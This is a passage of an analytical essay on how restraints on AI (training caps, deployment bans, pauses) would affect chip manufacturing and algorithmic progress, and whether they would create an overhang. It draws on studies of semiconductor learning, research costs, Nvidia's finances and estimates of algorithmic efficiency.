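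A higher return leads to more research only if the research is allowed and someone can pay for it. In Acemoglu's model, a company that expects a profit can always pay for the research, but a real lab that has lost revenue might have to lay off the people who could have made its models more efficient. The incentive would also be weaker if a rule limited how capable models can be instead of how much computation goes into them, since developers could then use a more efficient method to cut costs but not to build a stronger model.

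Both predictions can be right, for different inputs. If a rule limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, a developer gains from an algorithm that achieves more with each operation. A faster chip would only let the developer reach the limit sooner, and a company that needs fewer operations may buy fewer chips. Such a rule could therefore encourage research on algorithms while discouraging research on chips by shrinking their market. If a rule instead limited the number of chips, developers would pay more for chips that could each do more work.

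## Chips: how far hardware progress depends on demand for AI

The hardware on sale at the end of a restraint depends on decisions by chip designers, factory owners and toolmakers, many of whom also serve customers outside AI. A restraint could slow any of the following:

- The number of AI chips that manufacturers make, which depends on orders and on factory capacity.
- Price-performance, the computation a buyer gets per dollar of hardware. It depends on a chip's design, its production cost and the seller's profit margin.
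- Manufacturing technology, which determines how small the features of a chip can be. When engineers make the lines on a chip 30 per cent narrower, they can fit roughly twice as many transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area.

AI revenue affects chip orders sooner than it affects manufacturing processes. Buyers can cut their orders within months, but a new manufacturing process takes years of research, and makers of phones and computers will also use it.

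### From AI revenue to new factories

Money from AI customers passes through several companies before it reaches a factory. A developer rents computing capacity from a cloud company, which buys processors from a designer such as Nvidia. Nvidia pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, buys machines from toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML. If customers spend less on AI, each company has less reason to place its next order. The companies also respond to expected demand, because they order much of their equipment before they receive the revenue that will pay for it.

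Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how long a laboratory must wait for more computation as its investment grows:

| Way to obtain more computation | Laboratory's investment in computing | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent processors | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy processors | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
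| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A new factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). The last two investments are far larger because they include all the chips and data centres that the laboratory would buy.

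Upgrading a factory takes about two years because the machines, mostly from ASML, arrive 12 to 18 months after the order, and engineers then have to install them and get them working well. A new factory also needs a building and permits. Companies can sometimes move much faster. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, which would typically have taken one to two years.

Because of these delays, a restraint would be slow to affect factory capacity, and the effect would outlast the restraint. Factories companies had already ordered would keep opening after the restraint began. Once it ended, companies would have to wait years for any factories they had not ordered during the restraint.

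Epoch AI also argues that investors expand in steps, paying for perhaps ten times more computing capacity and then seeing what the resulting products earn before deciding whether to continue. Each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the wait, so Epoch AI expected growth in computing capacity to slow soon. Nvidia's sales do not show a slowdown yet. The company reported that its data-centre revenue rose by 110 per cent in the year to October 2026.

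If investors do spend in steps, a ban on releasing new models could delay new chip factories even while existing products sold well. Investors would not learn what the latest round of spending could earn, so they would have less reason to pay for the next one.

### What memory makers learned from production

Chip makers learn a great deal from production. When a manufacturer starts making a new memory chip, up to 90 per cent of the chips may be faulty, but with experience it can reduce that to under 10 per cent. Engineers call the share of chips that work the yield. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, cite an estimate that yield problems accounted for about 80 per cent of the cost of one common memory chip in 1982.

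Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the working memory of computers, using quarterly sales by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. Firms keep their costs secret, so the researchers estimated costs from prices. They assumed that a firm with a larger market share could charge a higher markup over cost, and used each firm's share to estimate its markup.

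They measured a firm's experience with a particular chip as:

E = Q₁ + α × Q₂ + γ × Q₃

Here Q₁ is the firm's own cumulative production, Q₂ is that of other firms in its country, and Q₃ is that of firms abroad. A value of 1 for α or γ would mean that a firm learns as much from a chip made by the corresponding group of rivals as from one of its own, and a value of 0 would mean that it learns nothing from that group.

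Each doubling of experience cut costs by an average of 20 per cent, with estimates for different chips ranging from 14 to 29 per cent. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip of its own as from a rival making one, and it made little difference whether the rival was in the same country (the average weights on rivals' chips, relative to a firm's own, were 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ).

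Rivals still contributed most of a typical firm's experience because together they made many more chips. Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 90 million. If a rival's chip adds 0.3 times as much experience as one of the firm's own, the firm has as much experience as if it had made 37 million chips itself, and 27 million of those come from its rivals.

If a government stopped that firm's production while its rivals doubled their cumulative total, the firm's experience would rise to 64 million. When it restarted, its costs would be 16 per cent lower, compared with 20 per cent if it had also doubled its own total. So a restraint on one country's chip makers might do little to slow learning, even for them. This holds only if a firm with idle factories can learn from rivals as easily as a busy one, which Irwin and Klenow did not test. But a restraint that reduced orders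 worldwide would slow learning everywhere.

Irwin and Klenow also examined a 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan, under which the Japanese government pressed its chip makers to produce less. For two generations of memory chip midway through their life cycles, the effect was roughly the same as a 25 per cent rise in Japanese producers' costs. Irwin and Klenow inferred costs from prices, so the increase may reflect scarcity more than lost skill. If so, prices could fall again soon after a restriction on output ended.

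### How much experience carries over

Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chip helped substantially with the next in only two of seven cases. When 64-kilobit chips arrived, seven firms entered the market successfully without having made the previous generation, while five firms left.

This weakens the reply to the overhang objection, because product cycles lasted only three to five years. Firms would lose little of lasting value if a restraint kept them from gaining experience with a chip that would soon be obsolete. But a generation of chips introduced after the restraint would still start with low yields, and manufacturers would need large orders to bring its cost down.

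The learning rate of 20 per cent is less certain than it looks. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average fell only to 18 per cent, but some individual estimates changed much more. The rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18 per cent to 1 per cent, while the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19 to 32 per cent. They also cite a 1992 study by Harald Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM after allowing for current output and time. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also reports smaller learning effects in DRAM after accounting for firms making several products at once, with the strongest effects early in a chip's life.

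More recent evidence covers the kinds of chip that foundries make, which are closer to AI processors. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) uses 17,089 survey responses, covering 2004 to 2019, from companies that design chips and pay foundries to make them. It excludes memory chips, and it treats each country as a single foundry because the data include only the country where each order was filled.

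Their estimate of learning depends heavily on what counts as experience:

| Production that counts as experience | Fall in cost per doubling | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

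In the broadest version, which the researchers prefer, the foundry's output of another technology counts 18 per cent as much as its output of the same one. Output in another country counts 14 per cent as much.

Unlike Irwin and Klenow, Goldberg and colleagues find that experience carries over between technologies. If they are right, foundries that made fewer AI chips while AI use was restrained would also be less prepared for the next manufacturing process. They could make up some of the lost experience by producing chips for phones and other devices.

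The high estimate depends on how one explains the prices of foundries that adopted a technology late. When China began making chips with a 90-nanometre process, its prices were already well below Taiwan's and Japan's, and they then fell slowly. Goldberg and colleagues attribute part of this initial advantage to knowledge gained from earlier producers. They allow for wages and differences in average costs between countries, which would include steady subsidies.

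But they acknowledge that the effect may include better machines from suppliers that serve foundries everywhere, and so may not be learning by doing at all. If ASML, one such supplier, improved its machines through research, the gains would depend on its research budget, not directly on how many chips each foundry had made. A restraint could still reduce that budget, but the gains wouldn't stop as soon as chip production did.

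Foundries appear to cut prices today to gain experience that will lower their costs later. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that the typical price would have been about 9 per cent higher in Taiwan, and about 2 per cent higher in Japan, if foundries there had ignored this future benefit. If foundries expected a restraint on AI to keep sales low for years, they would have less reason to offer these discounts, and prices could rise even before they lost any experience.

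### The research cost of Moore's law

Learning on the production line helps make existing kinds of chips cheaper, but fitting more transistors on the next chip also takes research. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

That figure is calculated from research spending. In an earlier version of the study, Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and more than two dozen other chip and equipment companies. They then divided the total by the average income of highly educated workers to find how many researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while density kept doubling about every two years. Their most conservative measure rose eightfold.

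Moore's law therefore depended on research budgets that grew almost 7 per cent a year faster than wages, enough to double research effort about every ten years. Companies could afford this only by selling more, earning more on each sale or spending a larger share of their revenue on research.

Over a few years, cutting research budgets would slow progress much more than failing to increase them. Suppose that research becomes harder only as density rises, at the rate that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply. If companies froze their research effort for five years, they would still achieve about 4.3 years' worth of normal progress in density, compared with about 2.3 if they halved it at the start.

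The second figure depends on the assumption that halving the effort halves the rate of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would probably cancel their least promising projects first and rival firms sometimes duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues test an alternative in which output is proportional to research effort raised to the power of three quarters. Halving the effort would then slow progress by 41 per cent.

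Defenders of restraint can use the study to show that manufacturing technology depends on money, but they also have to show that the money comes from AI, and almost none of it did between 1971 and 2014.

### Games, phones and governments

Critics can point out that memory became cheaper, transistors became smaller and foundries learned new processes during the decades when AI accounted for little of the demand for chips. Chip makers did not need demand from AI to make this progress.

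Gamers paid for the graphics processors that AI developers first adopted, and they remain a large market. Nvidia's graphics business had revenue of $9.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 62 per cent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia could therefore keep releasing better graphics cards during a pause of several years, each made with a newer process. Phone and computer makers would also want smaller and more efficient transistors. After the pause, Nvidia could use the same process to make AI chips.

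Governments pay for chip technology too. Goldberg and colleagues list major programmes, including $39 billion from the United States in 2022, $72 billion from South Korea in 2021 and a Chinese fund of $47 billion in 2014. These are announced totals for several years of spending. Of the 58 policies they examined, 30 aimed to support research and development, including worker training. Most governments wanted economic growth or more competitive industries, while some wanted secure supplies or cited national security. Governments would still have these reasons to fund chip technology if the use of AI were restrained.

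These other sources of money could keep manufacturing technology improving, though perhaps not at its usual pace. If the trend that Bloom and colleagues found up to 2014 has continued, keeping that pace in 2026 takes about 2.3 times as much research effort as it did then. Phones, computers and games once supported a much smaller effort, but they may not be able to support this one alone.

The price-performance of AI chips depends more on demand for AI than manufacturing technology does, because some of the gains come from designing chips specifically for AI. Phone makers benefit from smaller transistors but have little use for processors and cooling systems built for data centres. If AI use were restrained, designers might therefore stop improving the most specialised parts of AI hardware while transistors continued to shrink.

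### How AI became the main customer

Nvidia's chip sales now depend almost entirely on demand for AI. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that total revenue was up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57 billion a year earlier. Data centres also accounted for about $89 billion of the previous quarter's revenue.

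The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest data-centre revenue. Many of them also sell advertising, software or other services, so they could keep buying chips for a time even if AI revenue fell. The other $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from specialist AI cloud companies and from industrial and other businesses. Companies whose main business is renting out AI chips would probably have to cut their orders sooner.

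AI demand now supports memory makers as well. By the end of the quarter, Nvidia had committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion six months earlier. The company said the latest increase came mainly from multiyear contracts to buy memory, according to Tom's Hardware. A company has little reason to sign such contracts if it expects memory to be plentiful, so they suggest that memory is scarce.

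Chip manufacturing, however, depends less on AI than Nvidia's figures suggest. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so what it sold that quarter cost it only about $29 billion. Foundries and memory makers therefore received much less from Nvidia's sales than its revenue suggests, and they also sold chips to many other companies. A collapse in AI demand would remove nearly all of Nvidia's business but a smaller share of TSMC's.

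Nvidia's high margin also means that price-performance could improve at the start of a restraint. The company could halve its prices and still charge about twice what its products cost to make. If demand fell, it might cut prices to keep customers, and anyone still allowed to buy chips would get more computation per dollar without any technical progress. Laboratories could stockpile cheap hardware to use when the restraint ended. The gain would come only once, because Nvidia could not keep cutting prices without lowering its costs.

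### Would chip makers cut back?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* takes the chip shortage of 2023 as a sign that manufacturers were cautious. If manufacturers were reluctant to expand during a boom, they would presumably invest even less during a pause.

Critics have suggested that the shortage arose instead because manufacturers could not build any faster, or because Nvidia, with few serious competitors, limited its output to keep prices high. The delays in Epoch AI's table support the first explanation. A company that ordered a new leading-edge factory when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have had to wait until late 2026 or 2027 for it, and even an upgrade to an existing factory would have taken until late 2024. The 2023 shortage is therefore very weak evidence of how cautious manufacturers were.

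The continuing shortage in 2026 is slightly better evidence, since upgrades ordered in 2023 should be running by now. But manufacturers could have invested boldly and still fallen behind, because demand has grown so quickly.

Memory makers and foundries could lose billions of dollars if they built factories for customers who then stopped buying. They may have agreed to expand only because Nvidia promised in its supply contracts to buy from them for several years. If so, defenders of restraint are right that suppliers respond to expected demand, and a restraint that stopped Nvidia from signing new contracts would discourage the next round of expansion.

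The contracts would also protect the expansion already under way. Nvidia expects to meet $69 billion of its commitments by late January 2027 and another $203 billion in the following financial year, which leaves $118 billion for later. It earned $65.3 billion in profit in a single quarter, so it could pay its suppliers for some time after its sales fell. It might instead negotiate delays or pay to cancel some orders, especially if the restraint lasted a long time.

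The objection that companies would finish factories already under construction is strong for the first year or two of a restraint, because an owner who has paid for most of a factory saves little by abandoning it. But if construction has just begun, the owner can slow the work, or complete the building and put off buying the machines. A restraint with no end date would make either choice more likely.

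A finished factory adds to the overhang even if it makes no AI chips during the restraint. The owner could use it for other products or leave it partly idle, then switch to AI chips when orders returned. A new production line would still need time to reach a good yield. Installing the finished chips might take much less time. Nvidia says its largest customers brought its newest systems, Vera Rubin, into use in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

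After one or two years of restraint, factory capacity might therefore be close to what it would have been anyway. After five years or more, the industry would lack the factories it would otherwise have built, and building them would take up to five more years. Manufacturing technology would probably have been delayed less, since companies and governments would have kept funding research that serves other products. Developers could then buy better chips than before the restraint, but too few to benefit fully from the improvement right away.

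All of this assumes that the restraint reduces worldwide demand for AI chips. While chips are scarce, a supplier that loses some customers can sell to others. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter after October 2026, and Mint reports that this forecast includes no sales of data-centre processors to China. A restraint in one country might likewise shift chip sales to other countries without leaving any factory idle.

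## Algorithms: how far software progress depends on use and scale

Better algorithms could add far more to an overhang than better chips. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the computing performance a dollar buys for training grows about 1.3-fold a year, or less than fourfold over a five-year restraint. By most estimates, algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance threefold or more each year. At threefold, five years of undisturbed progress would let developers match an existing model with 1/243 of the computation.

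A new algorithm needs no factory, and once somebody publishes it, any competent laboratory can use it. Finding one still takes researchers, data, and chips for testing ideas. Some restraints on AI could reduce all three, but others would not.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Suppose developers need 9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train a model of a certain ability this year, and 3 × 10²³ next year. Their algorithms have become three times as efficient, so they can also train a better model with the same amount of computation as this year.

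*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) describes two ways to estimate the yearly gain. Researchers can pick a level of performance and track how much computation successive models needed to reach it, or they can fit a statistical model to the performance, computation and release dates of many models. Both methods have limited data because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used.

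A widely used 2024 estimate of software progress by Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Ho and other colleagues published a higher figure in December 2025. So did Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who measured catch-up progress, or how quickly it becomes cheaper to match what the best models can already do.

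| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | 16-fold (median), 20-fold (best guess) | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own guess (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are so wide that the central figures mean little by themselves. Ho also accepts that the true rate may be much slower than one of his papers found, as a critic has argued. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published figures of about threefold or fourfold a year match only by accident, because they describe different things.

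Catch-up progress can be fast because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for an existing capability but doesn't by itself produce a new one. If a worldwide restraint stopped the best models from improving, these gains would run out once small models had caught up.

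Ho finds the high estimates puzzling. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He suggests that better data explains part of the gain, and that some inventions save more computation in larger models. A restraint would affect these two sources of progress differently.

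### From users to better algorithms

In several of Stein-Perlman's feedback loops, the use of AI leads to better algorithms, and there is now some evidence about how strong these loops are.

The simplest way that use of AI can speed up progress in algorithms is by bringing in money for research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI progress as a set of loops, including one where better models earn revenue that pays for more chips and data. They report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that laboratories get most of their budgets from investors, who are betting on future sales. A short ban on sales might therefore leave research budgets almost intact. A long ban could cut them by more than the lost revenue, because investors would stop contributing too. Nobody has a good estimate of how strongly budgets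 respond to such bans.

Much of that money buys computation for experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computation in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models it released. A limit on the size of a single training run would leave most of this work legal if the experiments were small enough. A ban on serving customers might even increase the number of experiments for a while, since the company could run them on the chips it had used to serve customers.

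Users also supply data. A company that sells a coding assistant can record which suggestions programmers keep, then train its next model on that record. A ban on deployment would stop this data collection at once, while a limit on training would let the records accumulate for later use, adding to the overhang.

There is good evidence that data matters, but much less evidence that the important data comes from users. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) credits data with most of the measured gains. According to Epoch AI's summary of Millidge's argument, developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often machine-written text, and they pay specialist suppliers large sums for more data. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

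Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared several years of improvements in model design with improvements in openly available training text. The older text came from web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. The newer text comes from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the pages most likely to help a model. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading of their result, better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. A laboratory with enough money could keep filtering and generating text without any customers.

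Customers may matter more for teaching AI to do particular jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that AI will need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It argues that this is unlikely to stop AI progress from accelerating. If the worry is even partly right, though, a ban on deployment would cause a delay that developers could not quickly make up, because many of those examples would come from workplaces that use AI.

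AI systems also help with the research itself. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They calculate that for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computation, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI performance, would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Even Anthropic's fourfold gain, spread over the 16 points its models had risen since early 2025, is 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that figure to rise.

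A ban on sales would not end this help, because a company can use its own models for research without selling them. The table shows how two simple restraints would affect each channel.

| Channel | Limit on the size of training runs | Ban on serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Existing products still earn revenue, but investors may expect less growth | Sales stop, and investment depends on how long the ban should last |
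| Experiments | Continue below the limit | Continue while money lasts, and may increase at first |
| Data from users | Keeps accumulating, with less opportunity to train on it | Stops |
| Purchased or machine-written data | Continues | Continues while money lasts |
| AI help with research | Continues, but the models improve more slowly | Continues unless the ban covers internal use |

User data is the only channel that a ban on deployment would close immediately. A limit on training runs wouldn't completely close any channel, but it would slow the improvement of AI research assistants from the first day.

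### Gains that grow with the size of the model

If some inventions save more computation in larger models, a limit on training could slow measured progress even if researchers worked as hard as before. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to account for the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, which Ho and colleagues had estimated at 22,000-fold.

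Researchers trained small language models, changed one feature at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the inventions they tested saved less than half of the computation. Together, the inventions made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design of the early 2010s, which reads text one piece at a time. The total was still below 100-fold after adding other researchers' estimates for inventions they had not tested.

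The gains were larger in larger models. Today's language models use the Transformer, a design from 2017. At a low level of performance, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, but at a higher level it was 29 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 2023 training budgets and estimated that the switch to the Transformer alone raised efficiency 352-fold.

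Developers gained another 3.7-fold by changing how they divided computation between larger models and more training text. This change and the previous one account for 88 per cent of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. That total was 3,360-fold (about 2.1-fold a year), well short of 22,000-fold.

On this evidence, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have come from two inventions that developers kept applying to larger models. If so, algorithmic progress would slow as soon as training runs stopped growing.

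The evidence relies on extrapolating far beyond the LSTM experiments. Epoch AI points out that these used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the computation in a 2023 training run. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Ho observed in early 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data explains this more easily.

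Dependence on scale also has an awkward consequence for defenders of restraint. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula for it:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, T is training computation, and A is the largest amount of computation that current algorithms can exploit fully. Suppose that A and T both equal 1 when a restraint begins. As long as T stays at 1, C stays at 1 too, however much the algorithms improve. Suppose the restraint then ends and developers can afford training runs ten times as large. C jumps to 10 if research stood still during the restraint and A is still 1, or to 100 if A also rose to 10.

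Algorithmic progress that seemed to have stopped would then arrive all at once and multiply the effect of the new chips. But researchers would first have to find algorithms for large models without training such models.

### How much computation a discovery takes

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined how much computation past discoveries needed. He listed 36 inventions used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models that their developers had described in detail, and estimated how much computation was used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

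About half of the 36 inventions would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half would also have been possible if researchers had owned no more than eight H100 chips. Nine required almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some of these needed many chips for testing. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

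His result conflicts less with that of Gundlach and colleagues than it first appears to. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, less than a three-hundredth of the training compute that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. The Transformer, the most valuable invention in their account, therefore took little compute to develop, although most of its value came from later use in much larger models.

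Other discoveries may need more computing power. Barnett counted only the experiments that successful papers reported, which leaves out failures, later tests on large models, and everything that private laboratories kept secret. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". According to Gundlach and colleagues, the rule that developers followed before 2022 for how much text to train on was wrong partly because it came from models that were too small.

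The computation used per invention in Barnett's list grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding inventions that needed almost none. If that continued, a typical invention in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations, and a fixed cap would rule out more inventions every year. But researchers may have used more computation because they had more. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner.

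Researchers might also make up for missing computation by thinking harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible. They used data on staff, pay, computation and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They asked how much more computation each company used per employee as computation became cheaper relative to researchers.

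In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation is 2.58, so researchers can replace computation fairly easily. If the two contribute equally to research at the start, a laboratory that lost half of its experimental computation could keep up its pace by hiring about 62 per cent more researchers.

Their second model assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models. The estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, no number of extra researchers could make up for the lost experiments.

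Whitfill and Wu cannot tell which model is right, and they had only 27 yearly observations. They also had to assume that experiments always used a third as much computation as training. If that ratio changed much, both estimates could be wrong.

Whether the second model favours defenders of restraint depends on the rule. Experiments near the size of the largest models become more expensive as those models grow. If a rule froze the size of the largest models but let laboratories keep buying chips, they could run more of these experiments every year. The model predicts a severe slowdown only if the rule also limits computation for experiments.

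### If computing power stopped growing

A restraint that froze research effort would slow algorithms much more than chips. Chip makers' research effort has been growing fairly slowly, so they could freeze it for five years and lose less than a year of progress. AI laboratories have been expanding their research effort far faster. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the laboratories' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.

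In the simplest model that fits those figures, a given amount of research always adds the same amount to efficiency. If effort were frozen for five years, efficiency would rise 6.5-fold, or about 1.7 years of normal progress, instead of 243-fold. The first year of the freeze would contribute 0.7 of a year, and each later year would contribute less. If doubling the effort speeds up discovery by only 41 per cent, the five-year total rises to about 2.4 years.

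The total in years is the same whether algorithms normally improve threefold or tenfold a year, because it depends on how fast research effort was growing before the freeze. The calculation leaves out any help from improving AI systems and treats researchers and computation as a single input. A restraint that let either the number of researchers or the amount of computation keep growing would slow progress less.

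Several forecasters have considered a freeze or slowdown in computation alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithmic progress depends entirely on computation for experiments. In their model, halving the growth of computation halves the growth in the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. They apply the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that computation will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

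They call the central assumption contestable. As a check, they showed that task length rises steadily with training computation in two families of models, each trained with a single set of algorithms. This supports the link between computation and capability, but it cannot show whether a shortage of computation would slow the search for new algorithms.

An informal estimate from 2026 also accounts for researchers. In an online discussion, a forecaster ran the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, and estimated that if computation for both experiments and training stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI would automate coding in 2039 instead of 2030, making the wait about four times as long.

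Roughly half of that slowdown comes from slower progress in algorithms. The forecaster estimated from interviews and surveys that ten times as much computation for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Growth in that computation would then account for around 70 per cent of the growth in research effort. If it stopped growing, algorithms would improve at about half their usual speed, averaged over the first 12 years. The rest of the slowdown comes from training runs, which would also stop growing.

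The length of the delay depends heavily on when the freeze begins. In the simulation, if computation stops growing at the start of 2029, AI automates coding in March 2031, a delay of only about a year. Laboratories would keep the chips they had already acquired, and by 2029 they would have many more. The forecaster simplified the calculation in several ways and guessed that the errors would roughly cancel, so the fourfold figure is best read as an illustration.

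### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Critics of restraint can point to DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, as an example of research under scarcity. US-led export controls limit the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, yet DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less computation for training. This might be the price effect, with scarce computation pushing researchers to find ways to use less of it.

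The savings support that reading only if DeepSeek would not have pursued them with plenty of chips. Most of its methods seem to have come from elsewhere. Of the 17 inventions Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five, and he warns that developers cite their own work more readily than other people's. The other 12 were available to anyone who read the papers. Open publication therefore explains much of DeepSeek's efficiency, whether or not scarcity made its researchers more inventive.

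Laboratories with plenty of chips also want to save computation, because doing so lets them train a better model on the same budget. Algorithms were already improving severalfold a year while the leading American companies were rapidly adding chips. Chinese companies also don't seem to have changed how they divide their computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments use about the same share of computation in China as at OpenAI.

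A proper test would measure how fast Chinese laboratories gained efficiency before and after the controls, and compare the change with that at laboratories that could still buy chips freely. Barnett recorded how much computation each invention took to develop, but not how much it saved, so we cannot answer this question from his data. He thinks it plausible that strong limits would shift research towards methods that suit smaller training runs. On the present evidence, DeepSeek would probably have done much of this work without the controls.

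The case is also a poor guide to worldwide restraint. DeepSeek could read American research, and Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped it catch up. If every country stopped training stronger models, no laboratory would have a leader to learn from. The controls do show that restraint in one country need not slow algorithmic progress much, even in that country, as long as laboratories elsewhere keep publishing.

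### Could a pause speed up algorithmic research?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has listed reasons why a pause in scaling up language models could slow algorithmic progress or speed it up. Three point to slower progress:

- AI coding and research assistants would be worse than they would otherwise have been.
- Researchers may be able to make progress only by carrying out many training runs at least as large as GPT-4's.
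- AI companies might earn less profit to reinvest in research.

Two considerations suggest that a pause could speed up algorithmic progress. Very large training runs may distract laboratories from looking for better algorithms. A pause would also make it cheaper to reach the cutting edge, so a wider range of researchers and companies could do so, and they would have to compete on algorithms instead of size. On balance, Byrnes thought a pause would probably speed up algorithmic work, though without much confidence.

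Later evidence weakens part of his case. He did not expect AI assistants to matter much more than earlier programming tools, but by July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation running internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, stopping them would also free few chips for experiments, though it might free some of the company's best engineers.

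Byrnes's point about newcomers is harder to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have developed algorithms suited to large models because they expected to keep scaling up. Under a lasting limit, they might learn, as university researchers already have to some extent, to make much better use of the small training runs that newcomers can also afford.

However, the leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, and newcomers would need access to the best methods. Newcomers would also need a reason to invest, which they would have if they could still sell a more efficient model. If the restraint banned sales too, they would depend on public grants or on investors willing to wait.

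## What different restraints would do to the inputs

A restraint on AI would affect the cost of chips partly through the number that manufacturers make. The size of this effect depends on how much of the past fall in cost came from experience. Combining Wright's law with a time trend puts both causes in one formula:

ln(c₀/c_T) = a × T + b × ln(Z_T/Z₀)

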